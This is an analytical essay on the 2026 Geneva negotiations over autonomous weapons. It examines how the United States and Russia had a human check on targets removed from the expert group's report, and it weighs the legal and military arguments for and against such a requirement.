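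The lawyers also mattered because silence counts as agreement under the consensus rule, so a delegation must notice a change and understand it in time to object. A delegation of five or six people following amendments from two teams of ten, late on a Friday and with little chance to consult its capital, will miss some of them. The chair could have slowed the process, but the Group's mandate was about to expire and the Group had to adopt the report at its next meeting.

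Russia and the United States also had reasons to want a report, which may be why so much of the draft survived. If the talks had produced nothing, supporters of a treaty could have turned to the UN General Assembly, where a resolution needs only a majority. Russia told the preparatory meeting that discussing autonomous weapons in another forum would be counterproductive, and the United States also wanted to keep the subject within the Convention. Two diplomats told Le Poidevin that the United States had made formal diplomatic approaches to at least six countries to win support for its position on the draft. One of the diplomats took this as a sign that the US was trying to reach consensus.

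The following week, the governments that regretted the cuts explained why they had still joined the consensus. Germany said that all sides had to make concessions and that the process could have failed in many ways. Panama stressed that the elements are not binding and cannot weaken states' existing obligations. Mexico said the disagreements had at least shown which matters need regulation. Cuba called the text weakened but sufficient for further work. Switzerland wanted the missing elements to remain under consideration.

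Most of these governments treated the September report as a first step. They planned to accept the remaining text, obtain a mandate for treaty negotiations in November, and try to restore what had been removed during those negotiations. Singapore was more sceptical about negotiating a treaty, and said that a binding instrument would hardly be effective without the states that have significant capabilities in these weapons.

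### Growing support before the Review Conference

The number of states in favour of negotiations rose throughout the autumn. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70, including 66 parties to the Convention. By the end of the September session the number had reached 76, including a majority of the Convention's parties. Halfway through the Review Conference the coalition announced a total of 98 in its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

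An even larger majority formed in New York on 29 October, when the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a draft resolution calling on the parties to move on to negotiating an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference's final document and working papers. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

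The 163 votes and the campaign's count of 98 states measure different things. Countries outside the Convention can vote in New York, and a government can support negotiations before deciding whether the result should bind it. Neither figure could decide the outcome in Geneva, where objections from two of the five opponents had already proved effective in September.

The parties proposed incompatible plans. In a working paper of 4 November, the United States proposed a five-year mandate for a non-binding instrument, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next Review Conference in 2031. It argued that states could revise such an instrument more easily and apply it without waiting for ratification. On 13 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for a new protocol within about a year. They wanted the Group to settle the remaining disagreements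 during treaty negotiations instead of debating them again first.

The table compares these plans with a third proposal and with the eventual decision, as 日本時事新聞 sets them out.

| Proposal or decision | What the Group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six others | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
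| Proposal in a conference document | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument whose legal nature is still open | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Review Conference opened on 16 November with the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni presiding. The parties could not adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, 日本時事新聞 reports, and they dropped the introductory part of their final declaration because they could not agree on it. They were also unable to carry out the formal review of how the Convention and its protocols were working, which is the purpose of a review conference.

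As in September, the decisive bargaining ran through the last night. Russian objections defeated the attempt to agree on a mandate for a binding treaty just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, according to the Guardian's report as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Thoni told the news agency AFP that some countries, which he did not name, had objected to the word "negotiate" and that the parties had settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The final document does not identify the objectors either.

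The evidence for Russia's role in November comes largely from the Guardian, but Russia had already said at the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions. The United States had said in writing that it preferred a non-binding document. It may not have needed to block anything if Russia was already doing so.

The parties told the Group to write an instrument by consensus over the next two years, "without prejudging its nature". The Group is to examine how existing IHL applies to autonomous weapons, which measures would help states follow it, and whether the law needs codification and further development. It must then recommend, also by consensus, what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

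Some news reports described the decision as a collapse and others as a new path, while *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) described it as something in between. Each description has some justification. The new mandate is a real step forward because it calls for an instrument, while the old one called only for elements of one. The parties also rejected the slow American timetable. But supporters of a treaty did not get the commitment for which they had accepted the September cuts, and the Group could spend two years on a document that ends up as only guidelines.

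The conference formally endorsed the elements that the Group had adopted in September, without the deleted wording, and these are now the starting point for the new instrument. The main measures that 日本時事新聞 lists from the endorsed text include the chain of command, limits on operations and targets, and the ability to deactivate a weapon, so these survived. Under the text, states should also take steps against biased data and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The list contains neither a human check on targets nor a human assessment of whether an attack would be lawful. The newspaper's summary may be incomplete, but it is consistent with the Post's report that the human check on targets was removed.

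According to the same report, a human decision about a specific target and the timing of the attack appears only in the definition, where it exempts a weapon from the rules. Italy had told the preparatory meeting that, for weapons still inside the definition, people exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". If the report's wording matches this, a commander could comply by setting limits before launch, without ever seeing the target.

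No proposal to restore the target-verification requirement appears in the reports on the conference. The ICRC said a protocol should add two missing bans, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on those whose behaviour users cannot predict. The second ban would restore part of what the negotiators cut in September. It would not require anyone to look at a target, but it would give a commander better grounds for deciding in advance what the weapon may attack.

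The new mandate allows a state to propose the requirement again, either as a measure that helps armed forces follow existing law or as a development of the law itself. The United States and Russia would find the second version harder to accept, since both maintain that existing law is sufficient. The Group can first discuss either version at its session of 1 to 5 March 2027, and then at another from 30 August to 3 September.

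## The case for the requirement

Verity Coyle, deputy director for arms in Human Rights Watch's crisis, conflict and arms division, told the Post that the deletions could let machines make life-and-death decisions without human control. She expected more harm to civilians, less accountability and "a faster slide into riskier, automated warfare". Stop Killer Robots, the ICRC and several governments also wanted people to stay in charge of these decisions, but they did not all mean the same thing by it.

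### Warnings about the deletion and warnings about the weapons

Very few people have said publicly what would follow from losing the human check in particular. Even Coyle may have been talking about all the deletions. NV quotes her immediately after the sentence on verifying targets, so she seems to be commenting on that requirement. In *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, written for the South Korean broadcaster SBS, Yu (2026) presents her words as a response to the weakening of the rules in general. Yu's version fits better with the list of deletions that Human Rights Watch published in September, which doesn't include the check.

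Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of Stop Killer Robots, told the Post that the United States and Russia can block any significant progress that the great majority of states want. According to Yu, Coyle similarly complained that the United States promotes voluntary guidelines over binding rules when it wants to preserve a military or technological lead, as it did in talks on cyber and space.

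At the preparatory meeting a few days after the adoption, the ICRC called the report as a whole a "missed opportunity", according to the United Nations transcript, because it recalls general principles of IHL without turning them into operational guidance for the people who develop and use the weapons. Norway made a similar complaint, giving the example that the report did not require a human to authorise material changes to a weapon's mission and target parameters. Norway's example makes it more likely that negotiators cut or weakened the clause on mission parameters on the last evening. If they did, the text lost a second duty that would have kept a person involved.

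Other warnings that seem to fit the deletion are older or concern something else. They explain why campaigners wanted a human check, but they are not evidence of what its removal changed. In May 2025 Human Rights Watch (2025) warned that autonomous weapons would fire without a human operator's approval or review, which describes how such weapons work. Bonnie Docherty's phrase "a future of automated killing" comes from the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which presented an earlier report in favour of a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published four days before the Review Conference, attributes the danger to civilians to states failing to act there.

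### From a wrong identification to a mistaken strike

The argument that removing the check will cost civilian lives needs four premises. Its supporters usually make the points separately.

1. Machines sometimes misidentify targets.
2. A person or object can stop being a lawful target when the situation changes.
3. A human who looks before the strike can notice the error or the change and stop the attack.
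4. Without a duty to look, armed forces will look less often, and more errors will become strikes.

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, and Jessica Dorsey, who teaches law at Utrecht University, defended human judgement in Asia Times during the September session. They expect many systems to be technically inadequate because data from armed conflicts is scarce and almost never covers the variety of real situations. Their main example is a Russian drone that attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July and killed three civilians. Its operators had programmed it to fly to the station, and as it approached, its software chose the exact point to hit, probably the propane tanks.

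The petrol station attack is evidence that machines already make part of the selection in a real war, but it supports the requirement less than it first appears. People had picked the station, and the software seems to have recognised what it was built to recognise, so an operator asked to confirm the target would presumably have said yes.

Schwarz and Dorsey also argue that proportionality is a qualitative judgement that depends on context. In their view, attaching numbers to the expected harm and the military advantage only makes the judgement look precise. By this reasoning, even a weapon that never misidentified a target could attack unlawfully, for instance by firing on a tank beside a school.

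The ICRC's examples of targets whose status changes include a civilian bus that has stopped carrying soldiers by the time the weapon arrives, and soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. Such soldiers are protected from attack, even if they were lawful targets a minute earlier. A heat sensor may register little difference between a man lying in a ditch with a rifle and a man bleeding in a ditch beside one. In its August working paper, the ICRC said it could hardly imagine a realistic combat situation in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It mentioned possible violations of the ban on denying quarter, which means refusing to spare enemies who surrender.

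Neither example depends on a software mistake at launch. The commander may have been right about the bus at ten o'clock, and the weapon may correctly recognise it as the same bus at noon. The underlying problem, described in ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), is that users of these weapons probably will not know who or what they will strike, or when and where. Someone who looks at the bus just before the strike would know most of this.

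The ICRC did not draw that conclusion. In the final session's debate on the human role, it told delegates that IHL does not necessarily demand direct human control over the weapon itself, but that humans must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, according to the United Nations transcript. For the bus and the wounded soldier, the ICRC relied on two limits on targets that it had not found in the July draft. Neither would require a person to review targets. Their absence still strengthens the case for a check, because if the text allows a weapon to be sent after a bus, a person should look at the target first.

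Bangladesh came closer to asking for that. In the same debate it said that human involvement must not become "merely remote or procedural". It wanted a human to decide based on the expected effects and the circumstances of the attack, not just on a general legal assessment. This would not require a human to approve every target, but it would be hard to do without some knowledge of what the weapon is about to hit.

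A reviewer can catch an error only with enough time and usable information. Supporters of human control accept this, and many would not count a hurried approval as a check. Speakers at a 2025 event agreed that an operator with only seconds to approve a target does not have meaningful control, according to UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations. How often reviewers catch errors in practice is an empirical question, and automation bias gives some reason to doubt that they do so reliably.

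Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that software picks 1,000 targets and 5 per cent of them are wrong, which would lead to 50 mistaken strikes without review. Reviewers who catch 60 per cent of the errors would prevent 30 of those strikes, while rushed reviewers who catch 10 per cent would prevent five.

Deleting the duty does not automatically bring those 30 strikes back, because some armed forces would check anyway and others would never have checked. The rough formula is

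extra mistaken strikes = N × e × c × d

where N is the number of targets, e the share that are wrong, c the share of errors that reviewers catch, and d the share of targets that armed forces would check only because of the duty. If d is one in ten, the deletion leads to three extra mistaken strikes out of the 1,000. With a non-binding text, d may be close to zero for now. It would matter much more if the text became a treaty, and most of those who defended the wording in Geneva had a treaty in mind.

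Several delegations gave reasons to think that d is above zero, or would become so. Austria told the preparatory meeting that without legal clarity there would be a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations", which could undermine the law. Bangladesh objected to phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" because they risk turning safeguards into options. The ICRC pointed out that the draft measures were already a minimum. Some required only that a user be able to take a step, such as deactivating the weapon, not that the user take it. The ICRC also said that the measures reflect what armed forces already do with existing weapons. That makes the measures easier to accept, but it also suggests that many armed forces would keep using them even if the text did not require them.

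So the argument supports Coyle's forecast about the direction of the change but does not show how large it would be. The forecast also assumes that the deleted sentence was a duty to look at targets. If it was the duty to assess legality, as seems more likely, then c is the share of bad attacks that a lawyer and a commander would have called off before launch. They might have refused to send a weapon after a bus, but they could not have seen who was on it at noon.

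### How a human check slows an attack

Coyle forecasts faster automation without the requirement because the number of human reviewers would no longer limit the pace of attack. Ten reviewers who spend five minutes on each target can approve 120 an hour, however many drones are in the air. If no one has to approve targets, an army can attack as fast as it can launch drones, and its opponents have a reason to match that pace.

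Schwarz and Dorsey think that speed and scale could turn a crisis into a war, or a small war into a larger one. A false sign of an attack, or a sensor fault, could set off a real attack before anyone understands what happened. They also worry that leaders will overestimate unpredictable systems and attack first as a result. They say that an enemy's conduct does not release a state from its own legal obligations, in reply to the argument that full autonomy is coming anyway because rivals will adopt it.

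Requiring a person to check targets slows an attack, which gives commanders time to find out that something has gone wrong. This is a good argument for the requirement even if the person rarely spots a misidentified vehicle. Many armed forces dislike the requirement because the delay that prevents an accidental escalation can also prevent a timely defence.

### Who answers for the strike

During the debate on the human role, Panama argued for keeping the concept of human control, partly because somebody has to establish who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon breaks the law of war. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered in March, makes the stronger claim that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. Huxiu's *美俄在联合国闭门删掉了AI武器的“人类刹车”，11月将迎关键一役* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the deletion, argues that deleting human review removes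 the responsible party, because a machine cannot be tried in a military court.

If a brigade sends a munition to hunt radars and an officer must approve each target, there can be a record of the officer's name, the time and the picture on the screen. If the munition then hits a weather station, an investigator can ask why the officer approved it. If a commander approved only a list of radar models, the commander can truthfully say that the launch looked lawful on the information available, and the manufacturer can say that the munition performed within its tested error rate. Prosecutors in war crimes cases generally have to prove intent or knowledge, and in this second case perhaps nobody had either.

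The usual reply, that commanders remain responsible in any case, is legally correct, and Huxiu's version of the argument is too strong. The ICRC welcomed the final report's statement that accountability for decisions involving these weapons cannot pass to a machine. The state that uses the weapon also remains responsible for what its forces do.

The United Kingdom gave a more developed reply, which also applies to the change from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Portugal had argued that control must be inherently human. The United Kingdom answered that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force may need, and that focusing narrowly on responsibility at a single point in a weapon's life would miss the rest. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the draft still made clear that humans exercise the control.

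These replies establish that somebody is responsible, but an investigator must also be able to prove what that person knew and decided. In September negotiators also cut predictability, explainability and traceability, which makes the loss of the human check worse. Mexico had called all three foundations for human control and accountability, according to the United Nations transcript. A reviewer can tell an investigator what was on the screen, and a traceable weapon leaves a technical record of what it detected. Armed forces may still provide for both, but the text requires neither, so an investigator may be unable to reconstruct an attack for which a commander is formally responsible.

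*Why a treaty on killer robots would not stop human safaris* (2026), an opinion piece on the Northern Irish politics site Slugger O'Toole, raises another objection. It argues that humans decided to carry out the documented killings of civilians in Kherson and that investigators can fully attribute those decisions, but no court can get hold of a defendant. This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks that a name on a record will produce a trial, though a court that does get hold of a defendant will still need to know who decided what. The killings also show a limit of the human check, which can stop a mistake but cannot protect civilians from an operator who wants to kill them.

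Huxiu's own example, the American air strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, is weaker support for the argument. The commentary blames faulty intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI. These are failures in preparing a strike, and the Geneva text does not cover software used only for preparation.

### Norms and the states that reject them

The last argument for the requirement is that it might have restrained even governments that opposed it. Huxiu attributes this view to an unnamed Red Cross disarmament adviser, who says the agreements on landmines and cluster munitions work by setting a norm that even states that never signed are reluctant to cross. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) also argued before the session that if some states refuse to join, those that still value international law should go ahead without them, partly to protect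 important norms. Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New Report Identifies More Effective Routes to Protecting Civilians, Avoiding Insecurity* names the same two treaties as examples of an independent process outside the UN.

The comparison has some force, because a government that uses a widely condemned weapon can lose the cooperation of allies that have given it up, whatever its own legal position. But both treaties bind their members, and the September text is not binding. The treaties also ban objects, and people can find and photograph the remains of a cluster bomb. A human check is a procedure, and the wreckage of a drone looks the same whether or not an operator approved the target, so outsiders will struggle to shame a government for skipping the check. To work as a norm, the requirement would have needed traceability, which negotiators also removed.

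Sceptics reply that the main users would ignore the norm anyway. Singapore has related doubts about rules without the leading military powers, and *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes both the United States and China as abandoning efforts to prevent the worst outcomes of AI warfare. Le Poidevin reported in March that European states had recently withdrawn even from the landmine ban because of Russian threats. The withdrawals are evidence that governments may abandon a norm when they feel endangered, but they are also some evidence that the ban had constrained those governments, because a government that can ignore a rule has no need to leave the treaty.

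Another reply is that the loss may be temporary. The Huxiu article, written before the Review Conference, otherwise treats the deletion as a disaster but accepts that later negotiations could restore the clauses. The new mandate leaves this possible.

Stop Killer Robots has pointed to a way of starting negotiations without consensus. Under Article 8 of the Convention, a state or group of states can send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a new protocol. The Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views, and if a majority (at least 65) agree, a negotiating conference open to every state follows. More than 65 parties supported negotiations in September, but some might not agree to begin them despite objections from Russia and the United States. At the preparatory meeting, Panama said only that the option would be interesting to explore.

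Even if the wording can come back, removing it may do harm, because a government that does not want to check targets could argue that the parties considered such a duty in 2026 and chose to leave it out. Panama seems to have had such an argument in mind when it insisted that the elements cannot weaken existing obligations. That principle protects a human check only to the extent that existing law already requires one.

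## The case against the requirement

Neither Washington nor Moscow has publicly explained why its diplomats wanted the human check removed. The closest either has come is a US statement of 1 September 2026, three days before the last night of bargaining. In August the chair had suggested a sentence allowing people to control an autonomous weapon directly or indirectly, "provided they determine", from the attack's anticipated effects, that the weapon's use will comply with international humanitarian law. The United States objected to that condition. It agreed that people must make certain judgements in good faith, but did not think a specific determination of legal compliance was "a requirement of existing law nor always practically possible", according to the United Nations transcript.

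The condition was much the same as the clause on a human assessment of legal obligations, which is probably what the Post meant by the human check. Under both, a person judges whether an attack would be lawful. The US delegation therefore had a reason to want the clause removed, though nobody has confirmed that it acted on that reason. There is some evidence against this motive, because the delegate named the measures on changing a weapon's parameters and on deactivating it as ones the United States could not see as always necessary, but did not mention the legal assessment. However, the delegate had said that comments on the individual measures would come later.

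### The American argument from law

The United States argued that "control" and "human judgement" have no status in customary international law, the rules that bind states because states follow them consistently and believe the law obliges them to. It described them as components of complying with IHL, not rules or standards. IHL regulates attacks, and people satisfy it by judging in good faith on the information they have at the time. They can build those judgements into a weapon in advance, and the delegate pointed out that weapons have had automated controls for decades. On this view, a sentence that makes a human determination a condition of lawful use adds a rule that states never accepted.

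The US demand on 3 September that the text state legal principles accurately, and separate them from anything that is not law, follows from the same reasoning. The demand did not have to lead to a deletion. On 1 September the United States had said it would be simpler to write a longer list of measures from which each state could choose, because states have different obligations and apply them differently. A human assessment of legality could have stayed on such a list. But Ireland and Egypt insisted that the measures be mandatory, while South Korea, India and Czechia regarded them as examples. Perhaps the two camps dropped the assessment because they could not agree whether to make it a duty or an option, but this is a guess.

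The delegate who complained about feasibility gave no example, but one might be an officer who switches on an air-defence battery for a month. The officer can judge that its settings are lawful for the threats the army expects, but cannot determine on the first day that every engagement in the fourth week "will comply" with the law. Singapore made a related point that afternoon when it asked to keep the word "anticipated". According to the United Nations transcript, it said the legal standard is "prospective and not of perfect prediction".

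Better drafting could have dealt with this. Canada suggested referring to effects that people can reasonably anticipate, and the wording "is expected to comply" would have required the officer to forecast compliance rather than guarantee it. New Zealand, by contrast, thought the chair's condition too weak, because a commander might satisfy it just by making a finding of compliance, whatever the weapon then did. But redrafting would not have satisfied the United States, which objected in principle to making any separate determination a legal condition.

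A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the US position had hardened over the six months before the September session, and that Washington wanted something closer to guidelines than a treaty. Guidelines would suit the legal argument, since a government can endorse a human check as good practice without conceding that the law requires one. But the September text was already non-binding, so the remaining worry must have been about how others would later use it, in treaty negotiations or as evidence of what states believe the law to be.

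### Russia and Türkiye

Russia argued much less in public. On the opening day it called the draft a robust foundation and concentrated on the definition, which it wanted to limit to weapons "causing death to a person". According to the United Nations transcript, it considered weapons that damaged only infrastructure to be outside the Group's mandate. The next day it called the chair's suggestions on the human role a step in the right direction and asked for a reference only to IHL, not to international law as a whole.

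Russia's general view, which Le Poidevin reports that India and Türkiye share, is that existing law already provides the framework. That is not an objection to checking targets, and its link to the removal of the human check is an inference. If existing law is enough, a new sentence on human checks either repeats the law or goes beyond it, and Russia had no reason to want either. CIGI quotes a Russian diplomat who told a UN debate in May 2023 that human control was the priority for many delegations, while for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different". India, like Russia, opposed a treaty, but on 1 September it supported keeping the reference to ethical considerations, which negotiators later cut, so a state's general view may not predict its position on particular wording.

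Türkiye gave the fullest reasons for not making human control a legal standard. It told the Group on 1 September that it fully agreed with human control as a matter of policy, but that practice on autonomous weapons was still forming, so human control could not yet be a customary rule. In a separate submission on military AI, Türkiye listed human oversight among the challenges the technology raises and supported standards for responsible use.

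Another objection concerns Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that contains detailed rules on attacks and on the legal review of new weapons. Neither Türkiye nor the United States has joined it, and wording borrowed from the protocol could make it look as if non-members had accepted its duties. This is a reasonable concern, but Türkiye's reservations of 4 September show how a state can address it without deleting anything. They limit the force of "must" and state that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards, according to the United Nations transcript.

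Its reservation was about constant direct human control, which hardly anyone had demanded. Stop Killer Robots said on 1 September that the draft did not mean constant direct control, Germany said international humanitarian law does not require it, and Ireland included a sentence to that effect in its own proposal.

States mainly disagreed over whether one decision before launch is enough. Austria said it could not accept wording that implied it was. Ireland wanted people to keep, "throughout the operation of the system", both the judgement needed to determine that a weapon's effects will comply with IHL and the capacity to act on that judgement. It argued that otherwise a single determination before activation could replace human judgement indefinitely. Türkiye's understanding was that a weapon may act by itself within limits that a person authorised earlier, and Türkiye set no limit on how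 much earlier.

### Missiles that arrive in seconds

Singapore objected to Ireland's wording, citing air defence. It said that threats can arrive within seconds and that a human is unlikely to have the cognitive ability to intervene meaningfully in that time. Czechia similarly argued that several simultaneous threats may force a system into many engagements in a very short period, so it welcomed the chair's suggestion to drop the limit on the number of engagements.

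In a hypothetical attack, sixty drones approach a base and the defenders have one minute to respond. An operator who needs ten seconds per drone can approve six, so the base needs ten operators, each checking different drones. If the threat is instead a missile 15 seconds away and the interceptor needs ten seconds to reach it, the operator has five seconds to understand the situation and press a button, and adding operators doesn't help. This is a strong argument against requiring human approval of every target in every circumstance.

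Defence against incoming missiles and drones is a weaker argument for having no rule, because negotiators could exempt the weapons used for it. The exemption could cover weapons that fire only at those targets, close to whatever they protect, where an operator sets the sector, switches the system on and watches it. The Group's definition expressly allows later negotiators to exclude some types of system. The exemption would need careful limits, because armed forces may describe a munition that hunts radars deep in enemy territory as defensive if those radars guide missiles. Defining the exemption by the kind of target and the distance from the defended site would be safer than relying on the word "defensive".

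Attackers also value speed. *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kmentt, 2025) lists speed, efficiency and fewer casualties among soldiers as the reasons armed forces want these weapons. But an attacker usually chooses when to strike, and a drone that flies for half an hour towards a column of vehicles leaves time for someone to look at a picture of the target. The column may escape during the delay, which is a disadvantage, but not the same as the danger to a defender who could be hit by a missile while waiting for permission.

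The argument from speed also barely applies to the clause that negotiators probably deleted, because a legal assessment made when an officer plans the defence of the base takes no time from the gun crew when the missile arrives.

### When the enemy cuts the link

Türkiye's main practical concern was electronic warfare. It told the Group that weapons must keep enough autonomy to defend themselves, navigate safely and complete their mission when jamming or a cyberattack degrades communications. If an operator had to approve each target, the enemy could prevent a drone from striking by jamming its radio link. The side that obeyed the rule would lose the use of its drones where the fighting was heaviest. Unlike the argument from speed, this one also applies to weapons used to attack, so an exemption for air defence would not answer it.

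A weapon that has lost its link can still return, disarm itself, or attack a target that an operator approved before the link failed. None of these requires it to choose a new target on its own. India warned, though, that timely deactivation may not always be possible, and wanted the text to allow for redirecting a weapon as well.

The more flexible reply is to let the weapon continue within narrow limits, which fits the ICRC's view that people must control a weapon's effects and not necessarily the weapon itself. A commander could confine a drone to a stretch of front with no civilians, to tanks and military radars, and to the next 20 minutes. If jamming then cut the link, the commander's judgement would still be fairly recent. On the opening day, Brazil described the opposite case, in which a munition loiters for hours or days while circumstances change. A rule could therefore require a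 new human decision after a fixed time, and require the weapon to stop if none arrives.

Such a rule would make armed forces lose the ability to conduct long searches in jammed airspace. Those are also the missions in which the commander knows least about what the weapon will hit. Germany thought Ireland's phrase "throughout the operation of the system" went too far and proposed cutting it, while keeping the duty to retain the capacity to act on one's judgement. The cut would have eased the jamming problem but left open how long after launch that capacity must last.

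Türkiye suggested instead that when a weapon changed its own mission parameters, a human could authorise its later use rather than each change beforehand. It is hard to see how this helps a drone that is still being jammed, because an operator who cannot authorise the change cannot authorise the later use either. It works only if the operator gives authorisation before launch for changes that nobody has seen, which the clause was meant to prevent.

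### If the machine sees better than the operator

Another argument is that software may recognise some targets better than a tired human does. A soldier looking at a grainy heat image at the end of a night shift may do worse than a program that compares a radar signal with a stored library. A check that made identification worse would be hard to defend on humanitarian grounds. Neither the United States nor Türkiye relied on this argument in its statement of 1 September on the human role.

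But the effect of a human check depends on what the operator is allowed to do. An operator who can only veto the software's proposals cannot add a mistaken strike. Suppose the software proposes 100 targets, of which 95 are military and five are civilian, and an exhausted operator rejects one in five at random. On average, the forces then attack 76 military targets and four civilian ones. The random vetoes prevent one mistaken strike, but they also let 19 military targets escape.

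The requirement can also lead to civilian harm. If it prevents a drone from striking a target, a commander may use artillery instead, which could be worse for the people nearby. An operator who can choose different targets, and not just reject the machine's, can also introduce new errors. Better machine recognition is therefore a reason to limit the operator to a veto and to reserve the check for targets that are hard to classify. It is a weak reason to remove the operator, especially since recognising a tank does not settle whether attacking it would be proportionate. Czechia, which sided with the United States on several points, made the same distinction, saying that systems may identify and classify objects but that the legal assessment must remain with human beings.

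### An enemy that does not check

Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* describes how governments want responsible limits on military AI, but not limits that a less conscientious enemy could exploit. If one army waits for approval and the other doesn't, the first may lose equipment, ground and soldiers as a result. Ukraine, which is fighting Russia, told the Group that the wording must take account of the realities of armed conflict, and that an instrument's effectiveness would depend on whether states were ready to accept it. It also said that judgement and control are not absolute notions, but serve compliance with IHL and the protection of civilians.

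The fear that a rival will skip the check is an incomplete argument against a common rule. Two armies may each want both sides to check their targets, yet each skip the check because it fears the other will. The usual remedy is a rule that binds both. The two most prominent objectors in September were rivals taking part in the same talks, so the requirement could have covered both. Accepting it also carried little immediate risk, because the text was not binding and either government could have departed from it in an emergency.

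An army cannot tell whether its enemy is complying with a human-check requirement, because the check leaves no trace in the wreckage, and it will be tempted to assume the enemy is not. Limits on area and time are somewhat easier to monitor, since a munition that strikes far outside the battle zone or a day after launch leaves some evidence. Campaigners propose that willing states go ahead without the others, but this does not solve the problem for a state whose likely enemy stays outside the agreement. Of the four military arguments, the argument from competition is the hardest to answer for a binding treaty. It is a much weaker reason for cutting a human legal assessment from a voluntary text, because an army that makes such assessments while planning loses very little in the battle itself.

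### Why two rivals wanted the same cuts

Neither government has given its reasons. The day after the Post's report, the East Asia Institute, a South Korean think tank, published an analysis of possible reasons. As 谭 summarises it, the Trump administration's scepticism about international oversight of AI coincided with Russia's distrust of Western-led multilateral norms. The institute also cites the two countries' shared position as nuclear powers with permanent seats on the UN Security Council.

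Some evidence supports the first half of this. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 but joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in voting against a similar one a year later. The US delegation said the later resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. That objection concerns who makes the rules and would apply to almost any safeguard, however much or little it hindered military operations.

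Shared status as nuclear powers with permanent seats explains less, because France, the United Kingdom and China have the same status, and France was ready to accept the draft of 3 September as it stood. The United States also changed its vote between 2024 and 2025 without any change in status. A change of government is the more obvious explanation for the vote, but it does not explain why the US position hardened again during 2026. In its AI strategy memo of January 2026, which CIGI describes, the Pentagon ordered officials to remove bureaucratic barriers to the use of AI and foresaw AI agents in "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The memo's timing fits the hardening of the US position, but no diplomat has publicly connected the memo with the Geneva draft.

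谭 also mentions an unattributed view that both governments want to write the rules for AI weapons themselves instead of leaving them to the United Nations. This is only partly convincing, because in November the United States proposed that the Group draft a non-binding instrument, and Russia wants the subject to stay in the Convention. Both evidently accept a UN forum where they have a veto, so they seem to be resisting a rule that others could impose on them. That would also explain how Washington could remove wording from the UN draft while the Pentagon's own directive, then under revision, still contained similar provisions.

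## Whether existing law and national policy already require a human check

Deleting the human check would matter little if other rules already required armed forces to check their targets. Those rules could be the law on precautions in attack, which covers every army in some form, or defence ministries' policies for their own forces.

### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which sets out the duty of precaution, is the rule most similar to the deleted provision. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm. It also requires an attack to be called off if it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive.

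The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines "feasible" as "practicable or practically possible" under the conditions of the moment, both humanitarian and military. The definition comes from the Convention's protocols on mines and incendiary weapons. A crew with a working video link and half an hour to spare can feasibly look at a vehicle before attacking it, but a gun crew doesn't have time to check a missile that is five seconds away. Because feasibility depends on the circumstances, Article 57 doesn't prescribe a step that a human must carry out before every strike.

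The word "feasible" qualifies only the duty to take precautions. The bans on attacking civilians and on indiscriminate attacks apply however difficult the conditions are, so the lack of a practical way to verify a target does not give a commander permission to attack it.

Russia is a party to the protocol, so Article 57 binds it as treaty law. The United States and Türkiye are not parties, but the ICRC considers that the same duties bind them as customary law. Its study of customary law has a separate rule for each duty, including Rule 16 on verifying targets. Türkiye's reservations about the word "must", recorded in the United Nations transcript of 4 September, make it harder to tell how far a non-party accepts the ICRC's view. But those reservations concerned the paragraphs of the Geneva text, and Türkiye did not deny that its forces must take precautions.

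Additional Protocol I is stricter than customary law in at least one respect. It requires an attacker to presume, when in doubt, that an object that normally serves civilian purposes, such as a house or a delivery van, is civilian. The general rule, as the ICRC describes it, requires an attacker in doubt to assess whether there are sufficient indicators to justify an attack. On paper, Russia therefore has the stricter duty when a machine finds an ordinary truck.

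### Whether a commander can verify in advance

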